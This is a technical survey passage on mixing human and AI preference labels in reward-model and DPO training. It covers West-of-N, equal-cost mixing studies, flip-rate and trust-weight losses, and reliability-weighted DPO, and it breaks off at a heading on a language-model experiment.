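*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear gain from mixing human and synthetic comparisons one to one on the same kind of Reddit data. The synthetic comparisons used new responses, labeled by a model trained on human labels.

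They split the human-labelled pairs in half. They used one half to train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people would prefer, and kept only the prompts from the other half. For each of these prompts, they sampled 64 responses from the policy and ran an elimination tournament to find the best and the worst, using the preference model to decide each match. These two became a new pair, with the winner marked as better. The method's name combines "worst" and "best of N". The researchers could also discard pairs if the preference model's prediction was uncertain or the policy was unlikely to generate the responses. Finally, they trained an ordinary reward model on equal parts human and synthetic pairs.

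Choosing the extremes makes the label more reliable. Suppose the preference model's probability is never off by more than ε, and that for each prompt there is some pair on which people's preference is certain. The model gives that pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. With enough samples, the pair with the highest model probability also reaches at least 1 − ε, so its true probability is at least 1 − 2ε. For ε = 0.1, the label is right at least 80% of the time. The error may not be bounded for every pair, however, because a search for extreme scores also tends to find responses whose scores are badly wrong. Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 samples.

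Their comparison of ways to build the synthetic pairs shows how much the choice of responses matters. In the table, the win rate is how often the response that the reward model ranks highest among 64 samples beats a single sample from the policy, as judged by a separate preference model trained on held-out human labels.

| Training data for the reward model | Agreement with human labels | Win rate of its top choice |
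| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same half, plus pairs of two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same half, plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same half, plus best response against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Adding new responses alone did not help. With only two samples per prompt, the preference model had to label pairs of similar quality, and its errors cancelled any benefit. Pairing the best response with a random one improved the reward model's top choice but reduced its agreement with human labels, so the two measures again diverged.

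The most relevant baseline for mixing is a reward model trained on all the human labels. Pace and colleagues report that training on half the human labels plus West-of-N pairs did as well or better. They found that doubling the human data raised agreement by about 1 percentage point, while adding West-of-N pairs raised it by up to 2.3. GPT-4 also preferred the policy trained with West-of-N to the one trained with all the human labels.

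They attribute the result partly to the source of the responses. The human-labelled pairs contain text that the policy would rarely write, whereas the West-of-N pairs come from the policy itself, whose responses the reward model must score during reinforcement learning. Some of the gain in agreement with human labels can also be explained by the accuracy of the preference model that ran the tournaments. It scored 72.5% on human labels, because a model that reads both responses together can be more accurate than one that scores them separately. The new reward model, trained on the preference model's choices, matched that score but did not exceed it.

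Pace and colleagues also mixed half the human labels with labels from an outside model, PaLM 2 Bison, on response pairs from the dataset. This mix produced smaller gains than West-of-N, but West-of-N can't correct a bias in the human labels because its preference model learns the same bias. West-of-N's gains were smaller on helpfulness, where its preference model matched only 66.9% of human labels.

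### Studies that vary the ratio

Few studies vary the ratio of human to AI preference labels while holding the total number or cost fixed. Two recent studies come close, and both train policies with DPO. Driss and colleagues pooled labels from users of the Arena website with labels from Gemini, and were mainly interested in learned weights.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a method for choosing which pairs people should label, but one of its baselines replaces a random 6 to 7% of the AI labels with human ones. Together with the all-AI and all-human runs, this baseline gives results for three proportions of human labels. The number of pairs is fixed, at 161,000 for a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and 93,000 for Reddit summaries. The results are win rates over a model fine-tuned without preference data, as graded by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

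| Labels | Dialogue, GPT-4o as judge | Summaries, GPT-4o as judge | Summaries, GPT-4o mini as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| 6–7% human, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| All human, after correction by a model | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| All human, as originally labelled | 51.0% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

The win rate rises with the human share in all three columns if the corrected labels are the end point. But a model helped produce those labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. Even the 6% mixture therefore used information from the full human dataset. GPT-4o's labels alone were only 1.8 points behind the original human labels on dialogue and 0.2 points behind on summaries.

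With 4,000 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the differences in the GPT-4o summary column could be noise. The 3.3-point jump on dialogue is larger than that error, but it's hard to see how replacing a random 6% of labels could cause it. If the judge is wrong on about a quarter of pairs, replacing 6% of its labels corrects only about 1.5% of the dataset. Xu and colleagues also found that human labels on randomly chosen pairs barely improved the accuracy of their reward models.

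Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, fixed the cost instead. They know of no earlier study that compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They put the price of a human-labelled pair at $1.30, and that of a synthetic pair at $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. With $13,000 to spend, they varied the human share of the money from 95% to 99%. Because synthetic pairs are so cheap, even this narrow range covers very different mixtures:

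| Share of money, human / synthetic | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% / 5% | 9,500 | 63,700 | 33,500 |
| 97% / 3% | 9,700 | 38,200 | 20,100 |
| 99% / 1% | 9,900 | 12,700 | 6,700 |

The experiments used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained twice per setting, and an AI grader compared their responses with reference answers. No mixture's average win rate beat the better of the two pure sources, and several mixtures were worse than both. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, every mixture scored between 0.52 and 0.56, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for synthetic data alone. Qwen-2.5-7B came closest to an exception on helpfulness. With two of the mixtures, its better run slightly exceeded the human-only result, but the averages did not.

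Synthetic data alone produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off or got worse. Human helpfulness data alone had little effect up to $1,000, which buys 769 pairs, but at $13,000 it passed the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human summary data never caught up with synthetic data, and small amounts of it made results worse. Qwen's win rate fell from 0.41 untrained to 0.20 with 230 pairs, and reached 0.52 only with 10,000.

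This is the most direct evidence against pooling at a fixed budget, but it is weaker evidence about labels than it seems. The synthetic data had its own prompts and responses, written by an 8-billion-parameter model, and each policy learned to imitate the preferred responses before DPO. Mixing therefore combined two styles of writing as well as two sources of labels. The lengths of the summaries are a sign of this. They averaged 213 tokens for models trained on human data, 92 for models trained on synthetic data, and only 37 for the mixed model, which is not what one would expect from averaging two sets of preferences. The comparison also put mixtures at a disadvantage, because the synthetic-only figure is the best score from several budgets.

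### What the best ratio depends on

The worked example with markdown shows why no ratio suits every dataset. Take one kind of pair, with n human labels and m AI labels pooled at equal weight. Let b be the difference between the judge's preference rate and the human rate, and let v and v_a be the variances of a single human and a single AI label. The fitted preference then has a bias of mb/(n + m) and a variance of (nv + mv_a)/(n + m)². Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the expected squared error, which is lowest at

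m = n(2v − v_a) / (2b²n − v_a)

If the denominator is zero or negative, every additional AI label reduces the error. With a human preference rate of 70%, the formula gives these results for two judges:

| Human labels on this kind of pair | Best number of AI labels, judge's rate 90% | Best number of AI labels, judge's rate 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |
| 10 | 5 | no limit |
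| 100 | 4 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 48 |

With the more biased judge, the best number of AI labels is about four, whether there are 100 human labels or 1,000. As human labels accumulate, the best AI share of the pool falls from nearly all of it to less than 1%. With a judge that has a quarter of the bias, the best share is far larger, but it also shrinks.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, observed the same pattern on questions with known answers. Their cheap labels came from a small language model and cost a tenth as much as a correct label. They trained on the cheap labels first instead of pooling, and looked for the best mixture at each budget, with the price of one correct label as the unit. The best share of cheap labels was 100% at budgets of 17 and 65, about 90% at 257, 30% at 1,025 and zero at 4,097. When the cheap labels were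 more accurate, they did better alone, so the range of budgets where a mixture was best became less distinct.

An AI judge's accuracy depends on its size and on how the trainer uses it. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, agreement with human labels was 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model and 62.7% for the smallest. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compares two ways of using Llama-3.1-405B. When the model chose between two responses, it agreed with human labels on 72.8% of summary pairs and 60.3% of harmlessness pairs. When it gave rewards instead, agreement rose to 79.3% and 81.6%, so a ratio of human to AI labels tuned for one judging prompt may be wrong for another.

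With weighting, the influence of AI labels no longer depends only on how many there are. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analysed training on a small set of real data plus a larger set from a cheaper source. They found that the benefit of adding the cheaper data depends on weighting the two sets optimally. The test error of models trained on such mixtures approximately follows a scaling law, which they used to predict the best weights and how much of the cheaper data to add.

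Prices have changed quickly. Using September 2023 prices for GPT-4 and Google's human labelling service, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, a ratio of 11. For helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues' human pairs cost about 127 times as much as their synthetic ones, even though the synthetic price included writing the conversation and collecting 32 verdicts on each pair. A single verdict cost about $0.0003. At these prices, a trainer with the budget for 10,000 human pairs could buy 1,000 synthetic pairs by giving up only 8 human ones, so the judge's bias limits how many AI labels are useful well before the budget does.

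## One error rate or trust weight for each source

Pooling gives an AI label the same influence as a human label, however often the judge is wrong. A trainer can instead describe each source's reliability with one number and build that number into the loss. The simplest such number is the flip rate, written ε_s for source s. The probability that the source marks response A as better is then

P(s marks A) = (1 − ε_s)σ(d) + ε_s σ(−d)

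where d is the reward gap in favour of A. All sources share one reward model, and therefore one d, and only ε_s differs between them. With ε_s = 0 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With ε_s = 0.5 the probability is one half whatever the gap, so the labels carry no information. A source with a flip rate above 0.5 is wrong more often than right, and its labels become useful again once the trainer reverses them.

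*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced the model as Crowd-BT, a way to rank items using comparisons from paid online annotators of uneven quality. Crowd-BT estimates a quality of 1 − ε for each annotator and a score for each item. It alternates between fitting the scores with the qualities held fixed and fitting the qualities with the scores held fixed. This procedure can get stuck in a poor solution, so the starting values matter.

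In one simulation, 100 annotators compared 400 pairs of objects, with ten labels per pair. When annotators were right 67% of the time on average, Crowd-BT put 86.9% of object pairs in the right order, compared with 80.0% for plain Bradley–Terry. When they were right only 33% of the time, starting Crowd-BT with every annotator rated as perfect produced a nearly reversed ranking, with only 10.9% of pairs in the right order. The figure was 89.7% when the starting quality ratings came from five pairs with known answers.

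Crowd-BT doesn't need annotators to label the same pairs. With one label on each of 4,000 pairs, it reached 95.5% accuracy, and its estimates of annotator quality had a 0.956 correlation with the true values. With twenty labels on each of 200 pairs, accuracy was only 79.3%. This is convenient for mixed training sets, where few pairs have both a human and an AI label. The gain was smaller on real data, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.8% on 12,728 comparisons of document reading difficulty made by 624 mostly reliable people.

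### Three losses for a known flip rate

Let d now be the gap in favour of the response that the source marked as better, and let ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary loss. There are three common ways to include a known ε in this loss.

- The exact likelihood: −log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)]
- Label smoothing: (1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d). Applied to DPO, this is called conservative DPO.
- The unbiased correction: [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed in *Provably Robust DPO*

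Crowd-BT minimises the exact loss plus a regularisation term. The exact loss uses the logarithm of the average of the two probabilities, while label smoothing uses the average of their logarithms. Since −log is convex, the label smoothing loss is never below the exact loss (Jensen's inequality). Minimising this upper bound can give a different answer from minimising the exact loss.

The third can be checked by averaging the loss over correct and flipped labels. If the source reports the true preference, which happens with probability 1 − ε, the loss is [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε), where d is the gap in favour of the truly better response. If the source flips the label, the loss is the same with d and −d exchanged. In the average, the ℓ(−d) terms have coefficients −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε), which cancel. The coefficient of ℓ(d) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The expected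 loss on noisy labels therefore equals the loss on clean labels for every d.

Take ε = 0.32. Driss and colleagues' Gemini labels matched human labels on 68% of pairs, so this is the flip rate a trainer would get by treating the human labels as correct. The unbiased correction then multiplies ℓ(d) by 0.68 / 0.36 = 1.89 and ℓ(−d) by −0.32 / 0.36 = −0.89. In a group of similar pairs where the true preference for A is 70%, the source marks A at a rate of 0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.572. With many such labels, the losses lead to these fits:

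| Loss | Fitted preference for A | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.572 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.526 | 0.10 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.700 | 0.85 |

Label smoothing moves the fit away from the truth. The labels already contain the flips, and smoothing in effect flips them a second time, which gives 0.68 × 0.572 + 0.32 × 0.428 = 0.526. Smoothing can still help against overfitting, because it stops the model from fitting any single label with a gap above 0.75, the log-odds of 0.68. But a trainer who wants gaps of the right size needs one of the other two losses.

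Those two agree on average but differ a great deal on single labels. The next table shows how strongly one label pushes the gap toward the response it marks as better, measured as the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the gap.

| Current gap in favour of the marked response | Ordinary | Smoothing | Exact | Unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.79 |
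| 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.39 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Under the exact likelihood, a label that contradicts a confident model has little effect, since a flip is the likelier explanation. This makes the loss robust to flipped labels, but a confidently wrong model also learns slowly from correct ones. The unbiased correction makes every label push harder on the model. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this push always equals the ordinary push plus ε / (1 − 2ε), here 0.89. Flipped labels therefore pull harder in the wrong direction than under the ordinary loss, and the correction relies on having enough correct labels nearby to outweigh them.

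### How much a noisy label is worth

The information that one label carries about the gap d is the square of the rate at which its probability changes with d, divided by the label's variance. At d = 0, a clean label's probability σ(d) changes at a rate of 1/4 and its variance is 1/4, so its information is 1/4. A noisy label's probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d), which changes at a rate of (1 − 2ε)/4 there. Its variance is still 1/4, so its information is (1 − 2ε)²/4, which is (1 − 2ε)² times the clean label's.

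With ε = 0.32 that fraction is 0.36² ≈ 0.13, so it takes about eight noisy labels to match one clean one. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for policies that are linear in a set of features has the same factor, so the corrected loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean data. The fraction is smaller for clearer preferences. At a gap of 2.20 it is about 0.05, so it takes about twenty noisy labels to match one clean one.

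The same quantities determine the best weight. If y is 1 for a label favoring A and 0 for a label favoring B, then near d = 0 its mean is about 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)d/4, so 4(y − 1/2)/(1 − 2ε) is an unbiased estimate of d with variance 4/(1 − 2ε)². The most efficient way to combine these estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is proportional to (1 − 2ε)². One factor of 1 − 2ε cancels the denominator of the estimate, so each raw label gets a weight proportional to 1 − 2ε. A label with ε = 0.32 should therefore get 0.36 times the weight of a clean label.

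The exact likelihood gives noisy labels less influence without any extra weight. At a zero gap, a noisy label's push is 0.18, which is 0.36 times the ordinary 0.50. The unbiased correction instead scales the raw label up by 1/(1 − 2ε), so each noisy label pushes 2.78 times as hard as a clean one. A trainer who mixes corrected labels with clean human labels should also multiply the corrected ones by a source weight of (1 − 2ε)², or 0.13 here, because otherwise the least reliable source adds the most variance.

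Keeping the ordinary loss and giving the AI labels a source weight of 0.36 gets the relative influence of the labels right, but it shrinks the reward gaps. With 1,000 clean labels and 9,000 noisy ones on similar pairs, small gaps come out at (1,000 + 9,000 × 0.36²) / (1,000 + 9,000 × 0.36) ≈ 0.51 of their true size. If every kind of pair has the same mix of labels, the shrinkage is uniform and the ranking stays the same. If some kinds have mostly human labels and others mostly AI labels, the model will understate the differences in the kinds with mostly AI labels.

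### Experiments with artificial flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them at random. They trained some policies with DPO and others with reinforcement learning on an explicit reward model. The numbers are the classifier's average score for the text the policies generated.

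| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, unbiased correction | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased correction did best in both columns. Label smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model, which is easier to explain if smoothing protects against overfitting than if it corrects for flipped labels. The setting was close to ideal for the unbiased correction because the flips were random, the researchers knew their rate, and they had removed the pairs with nearly equal scores.

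The study also used Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue data, whose flip rate is unknown. It tested values from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best results. With Llama-2-7B, the correction improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. With GPT-2 Large, the order was the same but the differences were smaller. All of these experiments used a single ε for the whole dataset. The formula could easily be extended to give human and AI labels separate rates, but the study doesn't test this.

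### Estimating the flip rate

The obvious way to estimate a judge's flip rate is to count how often it disagrees with human labels. That count includes the humans' errors. If the two sources err independently, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate D satisfies

1 − 2D = (1 − 2ε_human)(1 − 2ε_AI)

With D = 0.32 and a human flip rate of 0.2, the judge's flip rate is also 0.2. The trainer who set ε_AI = 0.32 and ε_human = 0 would have treated one human label as worth eight AI labels, even though the two sources were equally accurate. A human rate of 0.2 is plausible. *ROPO* (2024) cites several studies that found noise of 20 to 40% in preference data from both human annotators and language models. If the judge and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes, D can instead understate the judge's flip rate, because shared errors look like agreement.

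Differences of opinion also inflate D. In the flip-rate model, σ(d) already accounts for people disagreeing about which response is better. If people split 80 to 20 on every pair, two people drawn at random agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. So a judge whose labels match human labels 68% of the time could have a flip rate of zero.

Setting ε too high does more damage than setting it too low. Suppose the true flip rate is zero, the labels favour A in 80% of pairs, and the trainer uses ε = 0.32. Under the exact likelihood, the model can't give the observed label for A a probability above 0.68, which is below the observed 0.80, so training increases the reward gap without limit. The unbiased correction has the same problem because it implies an impossible preference rate of (0.80 − 0.32) / 0.36 = 1.33. Label smoothing gives a gap of 0.44 when the true gap is 1.39, which is badly wrong but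 finite. I would guess this explains some of its popularity.

 

### Learning a trust weight together with the reward

A trainer can also leave the reliabilities unknown and learn them during training. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) do this in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, with a trust parameter α_k for each expert k in place of a flip rate. The probability that expert k prefers the first of two options is σ(α_k d), and the loss for a label y (1 for the first option, 0 for the second) is

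−y log σ(α_k d) − (1 − y) log σ(−α_k d)

A positive α_k means that the expert's labels agree with the learned reward, and a larger value means that they follow the reward gap more closely. When α_k is near zero, the predicted probability is close to one half whatever the gap, so the expert's labels have almost no effect on the reward. A negative α_k reverses the labels, so even an expert who is reliably wrong provides useful information.

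When the gap is near zero, the trust model matches the flip-rate model with α = 1 − 2ε. A flip rate of 0.32 corresponds to a trust of 0.36, the efficient weight derived above. The models differ on clear cases, where a source with a flip rate of 0.32 still gets 32% of even the easiest pairs wrong, while a source with a trust of 0.36 makes fewer errors as the gap grows.

Training adjusts α_k by gradient descent alongside the reward model. The derivative of the loss with respect to α_k is (σ(α_k d) − y)·d, so trust rises when an expert favours the option with the higher learned reward and falls when the expert favours the other. These updates are reliable only if the learned reward is roughly right. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves each product α_k d unchanged, and therefore the loss too. With four experts, a good reward with one adversarial expert thus fits the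 data exactly as well as a reversed reward with three adversarial experts.

Hosseini and colleagues use the starting values to settle the sign. All experts start with equal trust, and the reward model starts with a gap of zero on every pair, so the first step is ordinary pooled training and moves the reward in the direction most experts favour. The trust values start to differ after that. The researchers also divide every trust value by the largest one to fix the scale, and add a loss weight that further suppresses low-trust experts.

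They tested the sign rule on synthetic data, with four experts who each labelled their own 256 pairs. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned reward had the right sign.

| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Large random start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable experts and one reversed, the average trust was about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the reversed one. A second test covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten experts. When reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, starting trust at zero produced the right sign in about 99% of runs. Experts who reversed only some of their labels ended up with trust near or slightly above zero, so the method mostly discarded their labels.

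The researchers then used the method to train simulated robots. With three reliable experts and one whose preferences were reversed, it achieved about 85% success on Sweep-Into, a robot-arm task, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. A baseline that weighted all experts equally stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters suspicious comparisons one at a time, had about half the method's success rate. On a running task, the method scored about 800, compared with 570 for the best baseline. The advantage was smaller when the fourth expert answered at random.

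The trust method outperformed learned flip rates on a walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and one reversed. It held a score of about 950, while the same reward network trained with a learned flip rate per expert plateaued at about 850 and later fell to roughly 700. Either model can represent all three kinds of expert, so the difference probably comes from how easily gradient descent finds the solution. The trust method also had the benefit of extra stabilising steps.

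The experts were all formulas that applied a fixed reliability to a known reward, not people or language models, and the options were movements rather than text. *RE-PO* (2025) applies a related idea to language models by estimating each annotator's reliability together with the policy. It also depends on the starting point, and can assign high confidence to wrong labels if the language model is badly misaligned at the start.

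### Systematic bias defeats a single number

A mix of human and AI labels may have only two sources, so no majority of experts can settle a disagreement. In the earlier example, where only response A uses markdown, people prefer A 70% of the time and the judge prefers it 90% of the time. If both trust values are fitted and the larger is set to 1, the best fit gives the judge a trust of 1, people a trust of 0.39, and the pair a reward gap of 2.20. The flip-rate model fits the data equally well with a human flip rate of 25% or more. In both cases, training fits the reward model to the judge's preference and attributes the difference in the human labels to noise.

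Fixing the human source as the reference prevents this and also determines the sign. With human trust fixed at 1, the fit on these pairs alone is perfect, with a gap of 0.85 and a trust of 2.59 for the judge, whose labels exaggerate the human preference. With the human flip rate fixed at zero, the flip-rate model still can't fit the judge's 90%, so the judge's estimated flip rate goes to zero and the result is the same as pooling.

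The fit is no longer perfect once the data include an equally large second group of pairs, in which neither response uses markdown and people and the judge both prefer A 70% of the time. The right gap is 0.85 in both groups. The judge's trust should be 2.59 in the first group and 1 in the second, but the model has only one trust weight for both. With 1,000 human and 9,000 AI labels in each group, maximum likelihood gives a trust of about 2.1 and gaps of 1.04 in the first group and 0.42 in the second. The markdown bias is much smaller than with pooling, but the model now underestimates the gap by half in the second group, where the judge was right.

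Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) make a related objection in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They argue that a global flip rate treats all comparisons alike and so can't identify the wrong ones. They instead give each comparison its own weight.

### Whether loss weights matter in large networks

All of this assumes that a weight in the loss changes the trained model. Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* found that in image classifiers, the effect of most class weights between 1:256 and 256:1 faded once the network fitted its training data. A 2025 re-test found the same.

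The reason is easiest to see in a linear model with more parameters than examples. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this case with a squared loss. Each training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one parameter setting reachable in this way fits every example, so training ends at that setting whatever the weights, though the steps it takes to get there differ. The paper extends the result to very wide neural networks and to weights that change during training, including learned source weights, as long as they settle at positive values. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

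When Byrd and Lipton dropped part of one class from the training set, the network's predictions shifted, and compensating weights did not shift them back. So removing examples is not equivalent to down-weighting them in a fully fitted network. Training on a random ninth of the AI labels would still limit their influence, while a source weight of 1/9 might not.

The losses in this section would also behave differently from one another. Label smoothing still has an effect, because it changes the target so that the best gap for each AI label is 0.75. The unbiased correction becomes dangerous because, with ε = 0.32, the size of its gradient with respect to the gap never falls below 0.89. A network that can fit each label separately will therefore drive every gap upwards without limit, including those with flipped labels. Weights still affect pairs with two conflicting labels, because there they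 set a soft target.

Reward model training usually stops long before this point. In Byrd and Lipton's one experiment on text, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to level off, compared with the three or four passes usual for BERT. For reward models, one pass is standard, for reasons unrelated to weighting. *RLBFF* (2025) limits Bradley–Terry models to one pass because they are known to overfit beyond it, and *Command A* (2025) reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second pass over the same data. However, eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained were trained for two passes.

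Source weights should therefore work in reward models trained for one pass, and probably for two, since two is far fewer than a hundred. This is an inference from classifiers, because Byrd and Lipton did not train reward models. The collapse on a second pass suggests that a large model may memorise preference labels in far fewer passes than BERT needed. A trainer who uses several passes can check whether the weights still have an effect by training two models with very different source weights and comparing their reward gaps on held-out pairs.

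## One reliability weight for each comparison

A source's flip rate doesn't show which of its labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues introduced Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO) in October 2026 to estimate a separate reliability for every comparison while the model trains. It bases each estimate only on how strongly the label conflicts with the model's current reward gap.

### The likelihood

Let d be the reward gap in favour of the response that the label marks as better, and let m = 2σ(d) − 1. This agreement score runs from −1, when the model's scores contradict the label with near certainty, to 1, when they fully support it. Each comparison has its own weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that its label reports the true preference. The probability of the observed label is then

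wσ(d) + (1 − w)σ(−d) = 1/2 + (w − 1/2)m

This is the exact likelihood for a known flip rate, where each comparison has its own ε = 1 − w. At w = 1 the label is fully trusted, at w = 1/2 it has no effect on training, and at w = 0 it is treated as a certain preference for the other response. The weight is inside the likelihood. An example weight would multiply the loss, so setting it to zero would remove the comparison instead of reversing it.

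The likelihood alone can't determine the weights. When m is negative, the label is most probable at w = 0, so training would reverse every label that conflicted with the model and reinforce what the model had already learned. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for low weights.

### The penalty

Full trust costs nothing. The first loss of trust is expensive, so a mild conflict between label and model leaves the weight at exactly 1. The price of losing more trust falls as the weight falls, and below a certain point further distrust is free. Reversal therefore has a finite total price, which only a strong conflict can justify. With u = −log w, the penalty is

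λu − u²/(2a) if u ≤ aλ, and aλ²/2 if u > aλ

Here λ is the initial penalty rate for distrusting a label, and a controls how quickly that rate falls. A trainer sets them through two numbers that are easier to interpret. The cut c is the size of conflict at which a label starts to lose weight, with λ = e^c − 1. The saturation weight, e^(−aλ), is the weight below which more distrust adds no further penalty. With a cut of 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, λ is 1.72, a is 0.70 and the penalty for a full reversal is 1.03. Reversing a label with a gap of −2 raises its log-likelihood by exactly 2, which outweighs that penalty.

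### One round of the algorithm

Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit in which every weight is 1. As with learned trust weights, the likelihood has a mirror-image solution that reverses most labels. Starting with every weight at 1 steers training away from that solution.

Each round then has three steps. First, the algorithm computes d for every label and divides it by a robust measure of the spread of all the gaps, which gives a standardised gap z. Without this step, gaps would grow during training and a fixed cut would catch more and more labels. Second, it updates the weights. Labels with z ≥ 0 get a weight of 1. For the others, the formula of Luo and colleagues simplifies to

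new w = min{ 1, [s / (1 + s)] / (1 − e^(−|z|)) }, with s = max{ 0, λ + (log w)/a }

where s is the penalty's price at the current weight. Third, the algorithm trains the model with these weights, using the original gaps.

The table follows four labels through one round, with a cut of 1, a saturation weight of 0.3 and a spread of 0.5. A label's push is how strongly it raises the gap in favour of the response it marks as better.

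| Gap d | Standardised gap z | Ordinary push | Weight after one update | Push after one update | Weight after many updates at this gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| −0.20 | −0.4 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| −0.75 | −1.5 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| −1.50 | −3.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0 |

In the last row, s starts at 1.72, so the new weight is 0.63 / 0.95 = 0.67. This label now pushes least, although it would have pushed hardest under the ordinary loss. At the lower weight, s drops to 1.14, and a second update gives a weight of 0.56. If the gap stays the same, the sixth update takes the weight below 0.3 and the seventh sets it to zero. The label then pushes the other way, with a strength of 0.18. The label in the third row is never reversed, because at these settings reversal requires a standardised gap below −1.87.

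### ROPO, FA-DPO and PLC-DPO

Three earlier methods also treat comparisons individually. *ROPO* fixes how many comparisons to keep and discards those with the highest loss, so it can drop a flipped label but never reverse it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces FA-DPO, which predicts the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using a logistic regression on the responses' lengths, perplexity (how improbable the text is under the language model) and implicit rewards. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the standardised gap to divide each label among three possibilities (correct, flipped or tied) and mixes the three corresponding losses by a fixed formula.

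FA-DPO comes closest to modelling the cause of an error. Xu, Ye and colleagues did not include the label's source in its regression, but a trainer could easily add it. However, the regression's features stay the same when the two responses swap places, so it can capture lower label reliability when the lengths differ a lot, but not a bias towards the longer response.

### Simulations

Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO against several other methods on a linear model with known true parameters. They flipped labels at random in one test, and in another concentrated the flips on pairs with a feature unrelated to the true preference. The errors below are distances from the true parameters, relative to the size of those parameters. For these two tests, they are averaged over flip rates of 10 to 40%. The last two columns come from a third test, which flipped 5 or 10% of labels, all on clear-cut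 pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5.

| Method | Error, random flips | Error, flips tied to a feature | Share of flips flagged | Share of flags that are flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary loss | 0.632 | 0.666 | – | – |
| Unbiased correction | 0.406 | 0.556 | – | – |
| Exact likelihood, one flip rate | 0.385 | 0.530 | – | – |
| Discarding the least likely labels | 0.410 | 0.560 | 94% | 95% |
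| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.536 | 99% | 35% |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 | 95% | 91% |

RW-DPO had the lowest error in both tests, but the error of the exact likelihood with a single flip rate was only about 1% higher. Most of the gain over the ordinary loss therefore came from allowing for flipped labels, not from weighting each comparison separately. Individual weights mattered more for finding the flipped labels, but discarding the least likely labels worked about as well as RW-DPO. PLC-DPO wrongly flagged many labels as flipped.

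Every method in these simulations also benefited from clean labels, which a trainer may not have. Luo and colleagues chose the settings using clean labels for a random 20% of the comparisons.

### The language-model experiment

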